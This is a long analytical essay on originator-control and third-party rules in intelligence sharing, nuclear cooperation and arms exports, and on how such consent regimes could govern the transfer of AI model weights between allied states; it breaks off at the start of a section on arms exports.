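# The third-party rule and originator control in intelligence sharing, and their use for shared AI models

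## What the third-party rule and originator control require

The third-party rule is a convention between intelligence services that a service receiving material from a foreign partner may not pass it on to anyone else without the partner's consent. As usually stated, the rule also allows the recipient to use the material only for the purpose for which the partner supplied it. The European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights, in *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2017), described the rule as the dominant principle of international intelligence cooperation and also called it the "originator control principle".

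Strictly speaking, originator control is broader than the third-party rule. It covers any arrangement in which the originator, meaning the agency, state or company that produced the material, keeps the power to decide on further distribution or use after handing the material over. Suppliers of nuclear material and arms have such arrangements too. The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence because a government that gives an ally a copy of an advanced AI model has the same difficulty as an intelligence service that shares a report. It no longer holds the only copy but still wants a say in whether the ally may give that copy to someone else.

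### Three rules with similar names

The third-party rule applies to sharing between states. If GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, gives an intercepted message to its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), the NSA needs British consent before showing the message to a Norwegian service.

The "third agency" rule applies between departments of one government. For decades, an American agency that received classified information from another could not pass it to a third without the originating agency's consent. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, reversed that default for documents written since the order took effect, but older documents still require consent. The receiving agency may pass information in the newer documents to other American agencies whose staff have the clearance and the need to see it, unless the originator has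 marked the document to require prior authorization.

ORCON, short for "originator controlled", is a marking that American agencies put on particular intelligence documents. Anyone holding a marked document needs the originator's advance permission to distribute it further or to extract passages for another report.

In practice, these rules differ in what they allow when the originator has said nothing about onward transfer. A recipient state may not pass the material on, while a recipient inside the American government now may. ORCON is one way for an originator to reverse that second default. Anyone who drafts a rule for shared AI models has to choose between these defaults, and the choice matters a good deal because most possible transfers are ones nobody thought of when the material was shared.

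### The signals agreements of 1943 and 1946

Some of the oldest released texts come from British and American codebreaking. In May 1943 the Government Code and Cypher School, GCHQ's predecessor, agreed with the U.S. War Department (1943) to exchange everything that either side learned from the military and air force ciphers of the Axis powers. The agreement has no clause on third parties, but it limits the spread of the material in other ways. Only people who needed the intelligence for their duties were to receive it, and all recipients of the most secret category were under the same regulations, whichever country they served. If an officer had to mix that category with ordinary intelligence in one report, the stricter rules applied to the whole report. The clause closest to the later rule is paragraph 13, under which neither country could lower the classification of the technical information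 exchanged, or of intelligence derived from it, without mutual agreement.

Under an appendix on German machine ciphers, special British units carried intelligence from these ciphers to commanders in the field, and the officer in charge of each unit advised the commander on how to use it without exposing the source. Where security was at stake, the director of the British school had the final say on what the commanders received. The British had originator control because they ran the channel, so they did not have to rely on an American promise about material they had not yet released.

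An explicit third-party clause appears in the successor agreement, which the two sides signed on 5 March 1946, the date in NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. British and American officials had approved a draft on 1 November 1945. That draft, ANCIB's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), bears the name of the American party, the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board; the British party was the London Signal Intelligence Board. Its fifth paragraph rules out any action with third parties on communications intelligence except on these terms:

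- Neither side may reveal the existence of the agreement to a third party.
- A side that wants to act with a third party must seek the other's agreement, and must wait until both consider the action advisable.
- Once it has that agreement, it may act in whatever way it thinks best, and need not disclose the exact channels it uses.
- It must make the results available to the other side.

A later paragraph applies the same principle to distribution, allowing intelligence to go to third-party recipients only if both boards approve. Another bars either side from giving the intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially, unless the other side has consented in that instance.

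These clauses are stricter than the modern third-party rule. They cover all communications intelligence, so each side needed the other's approval even to share its own product with a third party. A British-American arrangement of 1950 on classified military information, since published by the U.S. State Department, is closer to present usage. Each government needed the other's consent to release information of the other's or of joint origin to a third nation, but reserved the right to release information that was solely its own. A rule based on the origin of each item becomes hard to apply once two parties have both worked on the same item.

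The definition of a third party also varies between texts. The ANCIB draft defines third parties as all individuals or authorities other than those of the United States, the British Empire and the Dominions (self-governing countries such as Canada and Australia). The Dominions were not parties to the agreement, but the draft expressly exempts them from third-party status on condition that any Dominion agency that joined in the work accepted the clauses on third parties, security and commercial use. According to the NSA, Canada joined the agreement later, in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, forming the group now known as the Five Eyes.

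A country in this middle class counted as an insider under the security rules, but sharing an item with it still required the originator's permission. An appendix filed with LSIB's *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955) obliged each of the two main parties to obtain the other's consent before passing any of the other's items to Canada, Australia or New Zealand, unless they had agreed otherwise.

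Signals intelligence officials added to the confusion by using "Third Party" for a kind of partner. A declassified NSA paper discusses collaboration to be negotiated with "Third Party Governments", meaning governments outside the original group that exchange intelligence with it. Under the third-party rule, a third party is anyone other than the originator and the recipient, friendly or not.

A shorter and more general wording dates from 1961, when Britain and the United States concluded a General Security Agreement for all classified information that passed between them. The campaign group Privacy International obtained the text through a lawsuit and described it in *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018). An annex requires the recipient government to use the information only for the purposes for which it was supplied, and adds that it "will not disclose such information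 to a third Government without the prior consent" of the supplier. In an exchange of letters that restates the rule, the recipient also promises to give the information substantially the same protection as the supplier does, and to respect private rights in it such as patents, copyrights and trade secrets. The promise to respect private rights would matter much more for an AI model, which usually belongs to a company, than for an intercepted telegram.

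Both wordings refer to a third *government*. Taken literally, they do not cover courts, parliamentary committees or private contractors in the recipient's own country, although governments have often interpreted the rule as covering overseers too. A separate annex to the 1961 agreement deals with contractors. It bars a firm owned or controlled from a third country from holding a classified contract unless the releasing government makes an exception.

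### A prohibition that consent can lift

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave probably the clearest short account of the rule in a 2016 case about what a parliamentary inquiry could see. The court called it a *Verbot mit Zustimmungsvorbehalt*, a prohibition subject to consent. The service that supplied the information keeps control over it and can permit disclosure at any time.

On the court's reading, a recipient that has grounds to disclose must make all reasonable efforts to obtain the originator's consent before it can rely on the rule to refuse. The German judges based this duty on a 2009 decision of the Federal Court of Canada. The court also held that the supplier's expressed intention is decisive on who counts as a third party. This is convenient for originators, and it means that the rule's reach depends on the supplier's intention as well as the written agreement. A recipient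 that wants to know in advance which of its own offices may see the material should ask before accepting it.

### What legal force the rule has

The rule is mostly an undertaking between services. The German court called it a generally recognised rule of conduct for security and intelligence cooperation, and observed that legal compulsion does not secure compliance with it. The 1946 agreement fits this description. The twelve paragraphs of its approved draft provide for no arbitrator or penalty, and either side could end the agreement at any time by giving notice. The draft also has no clause on what should happen afterwards to material already exchanged. That omission was tolerable for intelligence that would soon be stale, but it would be more serious for an AI model that goes on working after the agreement has ended.

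It was not even clear at first whom the 1946 undertaking bound. According to a covering letter of October 1956 in the same file as LSIB's amendment, the negotiators redrafted the opening paragraph so as to commit the United States and the United Kingdom as a whole, where the earlier text had committed only the organisations represented on the two boards. In the revised text the parties are still the boards, but USCIB and LSIB (1955) now appear there as representing "the U.S." and "the U.K." (USCIB, the United States Communications Intelligence Board, had taken over ANCIB's role.)

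States have sometimes put the rule into instruments with more legal weight. The German court pointed to a 2003 agreement between the European Union and NATO on the security of information, which contains the rule expressly. It also found the rule reflected in the German statute on parliamentary control of the services, under which the services generally have no power to decide what happens to information from foreign authorities. *Surveillance by intelligence services* reports that German and Croatian law require their own services, when they share data, to attach a written caveat (a condition on what the recipient may do with the material) that limits use to the original purpose and reserves a right to ask how the partner has used the data. National laws of this kind cannot make the foreign recipient comply with the caveat.

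The status of the 1961 agreement, which governed classified exchanges between Britain and the United States for decades, is less clear. Privacy International concluded that it appears to be a "sole executive agreement", which an American president makes on his own constitutional authority without Congress. Neither government seems to have published it, and in 2000 British ministers told Parliament that it was still classified. Privacy International argued that American law required the State Department to publish it, but also set out the possible counter-argument that officials in 1961 may not have regarded it as a binding international agreement.

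### Why services accept it

Because the rule has such weak legal backing, services probably follow it because they want to keep receiving intelligence. *Surveillance by intelligence services* reports that some services share intelligence only on the understanding that the recipient will ask before disclosing it outside the intelligence community. A service that breaks this understanding can expect to receive less in future. Most services also supply intelligence, and want their own material treated the same way.

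The originator is usually protecting the source rather than the content. The British regulations that the U.S. War Department accepted in 1943 warned that if the enemy suspected the existence of Ultra, the intelligence from high-grade ciphers, the Allies would probably lose it permanently and on every front. STANCIB and the London SIGINT Board's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946) applied the same reasoning to peacetime, and required each side to keep complete lists of the people it had cleared to receive the material. A recipient who considers passing a report to a friend can see the benefit but often cannot see the danger to the source, because the originator has deliberately not told him what the source is. Leaving the decision to the originator gives it to the party that knows the risk.

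The recipient also has some self-interest in complying. An American commander who revealed Ultra would have lost the intelligence it provided, as would the British.

### Weights, hosted access and copies of copies

A modern AI model that answers questions or writes software consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer sets by training. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error in its output and adjusts each number slightly to reduce that error. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model and change it. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running a model that size takes a rack of specialised processors, but a state can buy or rent those.

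Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as a ministry's own documents or text in a language the model handles badly. It changes the model's weights and behaviour, and it can weaken or remove the trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Suppose one block of weights is a table *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of training a whole new table, the engineer trains two thin ones, *B* (4,096 by 8) and *A* (8 by 4,096), and the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*. Together, *B* and *A* hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the original block. They can be shared as a separate file that anyone with *W* can use, but that is useless without it.

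Distillation transfers ability from one model to another without transferring weights. An engineer puts many questions to the first model, collects its answers and trains the second to produce similar ones. A derived model is one made by fine-tuning, distilling or compressing an existing model, or by merging several.

The alternative to handing over weights is hosted access. The model stays on its provider's computers, the user sends requests over a network, and the provider returns the output. The provider can keep records, refuse certain requests and cut the user off. It can also let the user fine-tune the model without releasing the weights. The provider keeps control by holding the channel, much as the British units did in 1943. This control is incomplete, because a user who collects enough answers can still attempt distillation, though the provider may notice the traffic. An ally might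 press for the weights themselves mainly because it dislikes sending its secrets through another state's computers or depending on a service that the other state can switch off.

Once a recipient has a model's weights, it has less self-interest in preventing a leak than the recipients of Ultra had. A cipher source stops producing intelligence once it leaks, but leaked weights still work just as well for the careless recipient. Most of the loss falls on the originator, which can no longer decide who has the model or keep it from people who would misuse it.

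### States A, B and C

Suppose state A gives state B a copy of a frontier model's weights, and B accepts the 1961 wording with "model" in place of "information". B wants to fine-tune the model on its own language and government files, use the result across its ministries, and pass a copy to state C, an ally of B that A knows less well.

Sending C the original weights plainly requires A's consent. Whether sharing them with the ministries does is less clear. The ban on disclosure does not cover the ministries, because none of them is a third government, but the purpose limit might. If A supplied the model for defending computer networks, for example, the tax office would not be allowed to use it. Under the German court's reading, A could also declare that it regards everyone outside B's defence ministry as a third party.

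If B fine-tunes A's model, it is unclear who owns the result, which the 1950 arrangement would have treated as having joint origin. The adapted model contains A's numbers and B's work, perhaps with traces of B's secret files, and B may object to A having any say over it. B might also send C only the small file of additions, if C already has the original from somewhere else, or let C train its own model on the answers from B's copy. B sends C none of A's numbers in either case, so it is doubtful whether a promise about disclosing the model would apply.

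## How consent to pass intelligence on is requested and granted

Before state B can ask state A for permission to pass a model to state C, A and B have to agree on whom B should ask, what the request should contain and how long A may take to answer. Allied services seldom publish such arrangements, but the United States has released the procedure its own agencies use for ORCON material. Much of that procedure can be understood as a response to problems that appeared within weeks of the marking being introduced.

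### The trouble in 1975

The ORCON marking took effect on 5 October 1975 under DCID 1/7, a directive on the dissemination of foreign intelligence. The CIA's *Use of Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator (ORCON) Marking* (1975), a file of memoranda and cables, gives the original definition. Agencies were to apply the marking where "unique source sensitivity factors" required strict compliance with the third agency rule and the originator needed to know and supervise how far the information spread. A recipient organisation needed the originator's permission to send a marked document beyond its "Headquarters elements" or to put the contents into another report.

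In a cable of 30 October, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies American military commanders, requested standing authority to send intelligence based mainly on ORCON material to the Secretary of Defense, the service chiefs and the senior commanders at home and overseas without asking the originator each time. A week later, as an example of the harm the restrictions caused, it reported that a warning about Syria had reached the American commander in Europe 12 hours late, partly because officials disagreed about what ORCON meant and partly because the DIA then had to remove the sensitive details.

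The drafters intended "Headquarters elements" as a geographical limit, so that any analyst at headquarters who needed the material could read it, but others wondered whether it limited access by rank. Outsiders also worked in headquarters buildings. A British naval officer ran a branch of the Naval Intelligence Support Center, and contractors from the electronics company RCA worked for the DIA inside the Pentagon. The CIA therefore defended putting further markings, against foreigners and contractors, on documents already marked ORCON.

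The United States Intelligence Board, a committee of agency representatives, oversaw the directive. Its file, *DCID 1/7, ORCON Control Marking* (1975), includes a memorandum drafted on 7 November, which concedes that "the current wide use of ORCON was not anticipated" and asks every agency to review its practice. An internal summary in the same file attributes the DIA's complaint to middle management's overuse of the marking.

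The CIA's Directorate of Operations, whose reports were the main difficulty, refused blanket clearance for the commanders and pointed to an office that already handled requests day and night. It allowed the DIA only to send its analysis of a CIA cable, under the same restrictions as the cable, to a commander who had received the cable itself. But the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence had already authorised the DIA, on 24 October, to send a weekly review to everyone on a fixed distribution list until further notice.

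It is uncertain how much damage ORCON did in those weeks. The DIA wanted looser rules, and part of its 12-hour delay came from confusion over a month-old directive. The CIA said the new controls had not materially hindered the more important current publications, whose editors already knew how to obtain clearances. Both accounts could be right, because editors of a regular publication can get permission for its usual readers in advance, while an urgent warning often has to go to someone nobody thought to include.

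### Overuse and the change of default

Leaving each decision to the originator protects sources, but it also encourages agencies to mark too many reports ORCON. The marking reduces the risk to an agency's own source, while any delay it causes harms analysts or commanders in other organizations.

The problem persisted thirty years later. An NSA official described the number of the agency's reports marked ORCON as "excessive" in an internal newsletter of April 2006, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published as *Taking More Counterterrorism Reporting Out of ORCON Channels* (2018). A review had also found that use of the marking often broke the rules. By working with the analysts who wrote reports on terrorism, the NSA had increased the distribution of such reports outside ORCON channels by 75 per cent. It planned to give each office six weeks to identify what still needed protection,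 and a senior official would then decide.

The 75 per cent figure does not prove that all the earlier markings were unnecessary. A presidential order on terrorism had directed agencies to share information without requiring the originator's consent, and the NSA had come to accept more risk to sources in return. But this new attitude to risk probably does not explain the whole change, because the agency's own review had found many markings that broke the rules.

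Executive Order 13526 reversed the default, so agencies may now share a classified document without the originator's consent unless the originator has marked the document to require it. The order's text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, allows sharing with any "U.S. entity" as well as with other agencies. Under the State Department's rule *Sharing other-agency classified information* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, such an entity can be a cleared state, local or tribal body, or a private company. Older documents still require consent, but the head of the originating agency can waive this requirement.

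The order is stricter about sharing with foreign governments. An agency that wants to give them another agency's information needs either the originator's consent or authority from a statute, a directive or the President.

### Asking under the present rules

Originators can still use ORCON for material they think too sensitive for the new default. *Application of Dissemination Controls* (ICPG 710.1), a guidance document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets out the present procedure. The Director oversees the American intelligence agencies.

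An originator has to decide on the marking case by case, and may not use it where another control would give reasonable protection. It also needs at least one of six grounds. The most obvious is that the document would expose a source or method that an adversary could then counter. The others cover:

- counterintelligence assessments that may need a limited readership;
- cybersecurity assessments of the same sort;
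- information used for investigative, operational or legal action;
- material whose disclosure could provoke foreign counterintelligence activity;
- material that another agency or a foreign partner supplied on condition that it carry the marking.

A recipient does not need consent to share the document within its own agency, with the headquarters above it or with officials who directly support the head of its department. It can also share with parts of the department that act on its behalf, and with their immediate customers there. This permission is wider than the 1975 wording and would probably have covered many of the commanders on the DIA's list. Recipients who may read the document still need separate approval before they take investigative, operational or legal action on the information.

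To share the material with anyone else, the recipient sends a request through the originator's electronic form, or by e-mail if there is no form. The request must state why the new recipient needs the material for its work, and list every proposed use and every agency that would receive the material. The new recipient may be outside the intelligence community, but it will also need permission before passing the material on.

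The originating agency has three days to review the request and either give its decision or explain why it needs more time, generally up to seven days. When immediate action is needed, such as an arrest or a military operation, the agency must answer within 24 hours. It must give written reasons for any refusal.

The originator is supposed to weigh the benefits of providing the content against "the risks associated with denying the request". Read literally, both favour release. This may be a drafting error, though it is consistent with the document's guidance that originators should also find "the widest appropriate dissemination" of their material.

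The guidance contains no rule for an originator that fails to answer. Since further dissemination requires permission, the requester must keep waiting or escalate the request. By contrast, the American Executive Order 13526 sets a deadline for declassifying old records. If the National Declassification Center refers a record to an agency with an interest in it, and the agency gives no final answer within a year, the agency's information in the record is automatically declassified. Silence can reasonably count as consent there because the secrets are usually about 25 years old.

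Disputes over refused requests can go up to the Director of National Intelligence. Under ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009), each agency has a board for such cases. After a refusal, the requester's board has five business days to decide whether to contest it. The two agencies' boards then have seven business days to reach a settlement and, if they fail, three more to send the case to the Director's office, where a review group has 15 to complete the file. An ordinary dispute can therefore take six weeks to reach the Director, who has no deadline for deciding it. Requesters can ask for faster treatment when lives are at risk or the need is otherwise urgent.

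ODNI encourages originators to approve sharing in advance, which avoids the need for separate requests. An originator may approve a person, a group or a type of use, and must put the approval at the top of the document in a form that both people and computers can read. ODNI can also set up secure online workspaces for analysts from several agencies. Once a senior ODNI official has consulted the agency heads about a workspace on a particular subject, that consultation counts as the originators' approval for members to post relevant ORCON material there.

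The recipient must log each further dissemination, including by e-mail, and report its figures every year to the originator and the Director. The originator's request form is supposed to record approvals and refusals. At least once a year, a separate counterintelligence office compiles figures on the use and possible misuse of the marking. ODNI's *Classification and Control Markings System* (2009) also requires every intelligence product to end with a contact at the originating agency, so that readers who want to share it know whom to call.

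### Release to named countries

When the intended recipient is a foreign government, an American official has to decide whether that government may keep a copy. ODNI's directive *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* uses "disclosure" for showing or telling the recipient something without leaving a copy, and "release" for providing a copy to keep. The directive dates from March 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence* (2015). Hosted access to an AI model resembles disclosure, and handing over the weights is release.

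Companion guidance, also called *Application of Dissemination Controls*, provides four markings with which an originator can record its decision:

- **NOFORN** bars foreign governments from receiving the material in any form without the originator's prior consent.
- **REL TO**, followed by a list of countries, permits release to those countries. Release to any other needs the originator's consent.
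- **RELIDO** leaves the decision to a senior release official, who need not belong to the originating agency.
- **DISPLAY ONLY**, also followed by a list, lets those countries see the material but keep no copy. A standard warning forbids its reuse in other products.

An originator can combine REL TO with ORCON. The named countries then receive the document when it first goes out, but nobody may pass it on without the originator's permission.

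Before approving release, the originating agency has to judge that the recipient will probably protect the material and will not use or disclose it in a way that harms American interests. ODNI's separate release criteria refer to protection substantially equal to the American standard. In exceptional cases, an agency may release intelligence to a partner with poor security if the expected benefit outweighs the damage from a likely leak.

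American agencies should generally answer one another's routine requests for foreign release within seven working days. If the originator refuses, the requester can propose different wording, and the originator must work with it to try to find a version both can accept. These duties do not cover requests from a foreign government that wants to pass material it already holds to another government. The REL TO marking requires that government to ask, but ODNI's directive sets no deadline for the answer. State B would be in this position, so it would need to negotiate a deadline with State A before accepting the model.

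### Telling the originator afterwards

In an emergency, an American agency can give intelligence to a foreign recipient before reporting to the originator. ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* allows this only if there is an imminent threat to life or a need to defend the homeland, and if the normal procedure would take too long. The emergency may include an event expected within 24 hours that would endanger allied troops or civilians, damage critical infrastructure or wreck a joint operation. An agency planning for a later event must use the normal procedure.

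The emergency power overrides any dissemination marking, including ORCON. The agency should still try to reach the originator beforehand. It must share as little as possible, with as few people as possible, and only while the emergency lasts. It must also obtain the recipient's assurance, in a signed agreement where practicable, that the material will not be passed on.

The agency must report to the originator within 24 hours or as soon as the emergency permits, and in any case within 30 days. The report must describe what the agency disclosed, to whom and by what means, why the threat was imminent, and how the recipient is protecting the material. The recipient is to keep, return or destroy the intelligence as the agency instructs, "when practicable".

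The security regulations beginning at *§ 2001.40* of the Code of Federal Regulations set a similar rule for emergency disclosure to people who would not normally have access. The agency has 72 hours to notify the originator, again with an outer limit of 30 days. The regulations also require an authorised federal body to keep physical custody of the classified information, except in the most extraordinary circumstances. This condition is more useful for AI models.

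### A consent procedure for weights

States A and B could adapt most of this procedure to a model's weights. A reasonable first draft would have seven terms:

1. **Approved list.** The agreement names the offices in B that may hold the weights, the sites where they may keep them and the purposes they may use them for. It also names any other state that A has approved in advance. A and B review the list every year.
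2. **Named contact.** Each government designates an office, staffed day and night, that sends or answers requests.
3. **Request.** For any transfer outside the list, B states which version it wants to send, who would receive it, what they would do with it (including any fine-tuning), how they would protect it and why hosted access would not be enough.
4. **Time limit.** A answers within 30 days, or explains within that time why it needs up to 30 more. It gives written reasons for a refusal and offers an alternative if it can.
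5. **Silence.** If A misses the deadline, the request goes to a minister in each government. B may not transfer anything until A agrees in writing.
6. **Register of copies.** B signs for the weights and records every stored copy, with its location and the official responsible for it. B reports the register to A once a year.
7. **Emergency.** B may run the model on C's behalf, or give C's staff hosted access, without asking first. It reports to A within 24 hours and stops when the emergency is over. It may not give C the weights.

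The contact office, the written reasons, the annual report and the form of the request carry over from American practice almost unchanged, although B has to supply more detail in the request. The deadline has to be longer than three days. The originator usually knows already whether a report would expose a source, but before agreeing to a transfer of weights, A would have to examine C's computer security and consider what C could do with the model after further training.

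A should be more cautious about which countries it approves to receive a model than about which it approves to receive reports. When an originator removes a country from a distribution list for reports, it loses control only of the reports already sent. If A removes C from the list for a model, C won't get the next version but can keep using the one it has indefinitely. A should therefore list a state only if it would be content for that state to keep the model even after relations had worsened. A might start from one of the communities of pre-approved recipients in American arms law. But a list of countries isn't specific enough by itself, because B's approved offices may employ people from elsewhere, as the British officer and the RCA contractors of 1975 show. The list should therefore also state whether foreign staff and contractors may have access.

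A will probably be too ready to refuse, for the same reason that American agencies overused ORCON. But delay matters less here. An intelligence agency issues reports every day and cannot foresee who will need them, whereas B might ask to transfer a model only a few times a year. C could also use hosted access while it waited, if A agreed. Case-by-case consent therefore suits weights better than it suits most intelligence reports, as long as B does not need fresh permission for each backup or each move between its own approved sites. If it did, the volume of requests would soon recreate the DIA's problem.

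Treating silence as refusal lets A stall, but treating it as consent would be worse, because a missed e-mail could permanently give the weights to a state that A would have refused. The parties also can't copy the American system of appeals, in which the Director of National Intelligence has the final say in disputes between agencies, because A and B have no common superior. Referring the matter to ministers puts pressure on A to answer, but if A still refuses, B has to accept it.

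The nearest model for the register is the American treatment of foreign Top Secret documents. When an agreement requires this treatment, the Code of Federal Regulations requires an agency to keep records of receipt, internal distribution, access, copying, transmittal and destruction. The agency also needs the originating government's consent to copy a document, and someone must witness its destruction. Requiring consent for every copy would be unworkable with model weights, because a computer makes a new copy whenever it loads the model into memory. The register can sensibly cover only stored copies, at the level of the site or the storage system.

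It also depends on B's honesty. A witness who watches technicians erase a drive cannot tell whether B kept an unregistered copy, which would work as well as the original. Technical registers and keys might give A some independent evidence, but a paper register mainly helps an honest recipient keep track of what it has.

The American emergency procedure depends on most intelligence losing its value over time. If an agency warns a foreign army about an attack expected tomorrow, the warning may be much less sensitive by the time the originator reads the report, though the source may still be at risk. But model weights that B gave to C during an emergency would be just as useful to C a year later. A could demand their return or destruction, but would have no reliable way to confirm that C had complied.

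For this reason the emergency term lets B share the use of the model but not the weights. Suppose attackers are shutting down C's power grid and C needs the model to find the fault in its control software. C can send the files to B, whose staff run the model and return the results. If the attack has also cut C's network connections, B can send its own team with a computer that holds the weights and take it home afterwards. This follows the American condition on physical custody. The arrangement would fail if B's team lost control of the computer, or if C were too secretive to let B see its files. C would then have to do without the model until A answered. A government that finds this unacceptable should apply for a place on the approved list before it has an emergency.

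## Consent rights in nuclear, arms and export agreements

A right to refuse the onward transfer of an AI model would have many precedents outside intelligence. For more than eighty years, states have supplied atomic secrets, reactors, missiles and computer chips on condition that the recipient get consent before passing them on. Some of these arrangements go further than the third-party rule and also require consent before the recipient alters the technology or puts it to a new use.

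### The Quebec Agreement

In August 1943, Britain and the United States combined their atomic bomb projects. Roosevelt and Churchill set out the terms in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Each side promised never to use the weapon against the other, and not to use it against third parties without the other's consent. Neither would give third parties any information about the project "except by mutual consent". A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian was to settle questions about what the agreement meant.

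Like the signals agreement the two countries drafted two years later, the promise about information covered each side's own work as well as what it had received. The promise about use has no equivalent in intelligence sharing. A service may need permission to act on a report it receives, but the service that wrote the report doesn't need the recipient's permission. At Quebec, each government gained a veto over the other's use of a weapon that scientists from both countries were helping to design. The Americans asked for Britain's agreement to use the bomb against Japan, and Field Marshal Wilson gave it at a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee on 4 July 1945.

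Britain made a large concession in the same document. It let the American President decide Britain's share of any commercial benefits from atomic energy after the war, because the United States was paying most of the production costs.

Very few people knew about the agreement. It took effect on signature, according to UK Parliament's record of the *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), but Britain did not publish it until 1954. In a Commons exchange that April (Hansard, 1954), Herbert Morrison, who had served in the War Cabinet, said that the War Cabinet had never learned of the agreement. Churchill replied that he had addressed a telegram to the War Cabinet, but that the reference to Tube Alloys might have "slipped out at some point or other". In Washington, leading senators first learned of the British veto in 1947.

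### How American law overrode it

In November 1945, the American, British and Canadian leaders signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how they soon disagreed about what this meant. Britain had decided to build reactors to make plutonium and expected American help. Truman answered that he had agreed to share basic scientific information, not plant designs. American officials also worried that the United Nations Charter would oblige them to register any new agreement, and that registering it could upset the ongoing negotiations on international control of atomic energy.

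Congress settled the argument with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed on 1 August. The Act banned exchanges with other nations on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This made the cooperation that Britain expected illegal, although the Act did not cancel the Quebec Agreement by name. Most of the members who voted for the Act did not know that the agreement existed. The Combined Policy Committee could interpret the agreement but had no authority over Congress.

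Britain's main leverage was uranium. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, Britain and the United States split newly available ore equally, so stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened talks in late 1947. The resulting arrangement of January 1948 replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended Britain's veto over use of the bomb. The United States then took most of the ore. The two countries continued to share information in nine agreed areas, but less freely than Britain wanted, and Arneson called the 1946 Act the "inhibiting factor".

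An agreement on shared models would have the same weakness if only the two executives knew about it. State A's government might promise to give state B every new version of a model, or to consult B before using it in certain operations, and A's legislature could then forbid either. B's legislature could also override A's right of consent, for example by requiring B's government to give the model to a regional body. Both legislatures should therefore see the agreement before it takes effect, even if some of its annexes have to stay secret.

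Congress relaxed its ban in October 1951 with an amendment, *Public Law 235* (1951), that allowed the government to share certain restricted data with other nations. Under the current U.S. Code, the President may share more, including some data on atomic weapons, with an ally that contributes substantially to mutual defence. The President must first determine that sharing the data does not pose an unreasonable risk, and the ally must have a cooperation agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act.

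### Section 123 and material that changes form

Section 123 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, "Cooperation With Other Nations", is used mainly for civil purposes. A country must have an agreement under this section to buy American reactors or nuclear fuel. Congress added most of the present conditions in 1978, four years after India exploded a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

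Two processes caused particular concern. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. Either can make material for a bomb out of material that a country bought for a power station. In a civil agreement with a country that has no nuclear weapons, the United States must obtain these undertakings:

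- The recipient will not transfer the material or equipment, or any plutonium or enriched uranium that it produces with them, beyond its jurisdiction without American consent.
- It will not enrich or reprocess the material without prior approval. For plutonium, highly enriched uranium and anything that has been in a reactor, it also needs approval before the material is "altered in form or content" in any other way.
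- It will store plutonium and highly enriched uranium only at sites that the United States has approved.
- It will not use any of the material or equipment for explosives or for any other military purpose.
- It will return what it received, and what it produced, if the United States demands this after the recipient has exploded a nuclear device or ended its agreement on international safeguards.

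These rights extend to material that never belonged to the United States. If a country buys an American reactor and fuels it with uranium from Kazakhstan, it needs American approval to separate the plutonium the reactor produces, because the reactor is American. If the country uses sensitive American technology, such as the design of an enrichment plant, to build its own plant, all the conditions also apply to that plant and to what it makes.

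These provisions give State A a very strong precedent for a claim over derived models. The clause on alteration corresponds to a duty to ask before fine-tuning, and the clause on produced material corresponds to a claim over the resulting model. The condition on know-how is the closest equivalent to a claim over distillation.

The analogy between nuclear material and shared models is weaker when contributions are mixed. Nuclear suppliers generally treat material of the same kind as interchangeable and divide it by quantity. If a plant blends 30 tonnes of uranium that are under American consent rights with 70 tonnes that are not, 30 per cent of the output stays under those rights. A merged model can't be divided this way. Its weights may be an average of the weights of two models, one supplied by A and the other by B, so nobody can separate A's share from B's. A would have to claim the whole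 merged model or give up its claim, and B could reasonably object if A claimed the whole.

A supplier can approve some activities in advance and rule out others instead of deciding every request separately. The 1988 agreement between the United States and Japan gives advance approval for reprocessing at listed plants. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich or reprocess on its territory. For a model, A could approve in advance any fine-tuning on B's language and administrative documents at listed sites, so that B's ministries could adjust their copies without asking each time. A could require a request for other training and forbid training that removes the model's refusals to help with weapons.

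Section 123 agreements also avoid two faults of the older arrangements. The President must submit each agreement to Congress before it takes effect, so Congress cannot later claim ignorance. The safeguards last as long as the recipient controls the material, even if either side ends the agreement. The 1946 signals agreement had no such clause, and an agreement on model weights should copy the nuclear clause.

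Copying the inspections would be much harder. The International Atomic Energy Agency can weigh nuclear material, compare the result with the operator's accounts, seal containers and leave cameras running. A reprocessing plant is large and expensive, and it gives off detectable traces. B could fine-tune a copy of the weights on a few rented processors in an ordinary data centre, and A would probably never know. The nuclear clauses provide good wording for a promise about alteration, but much of their effectiveness depends on inspectors who can check compliance.

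### Arms: a new owner or a new purpose

Under the Arms Export Control Act, a government that buys American weapons must agree to get the President's consent before transferring them to anyone who is not its own "officer, employee, or agent", or using them for purposes other than those for which it received them. It must also protect them about as well as the United States does. A government that commits a substantial violation can lose the right to buy more.

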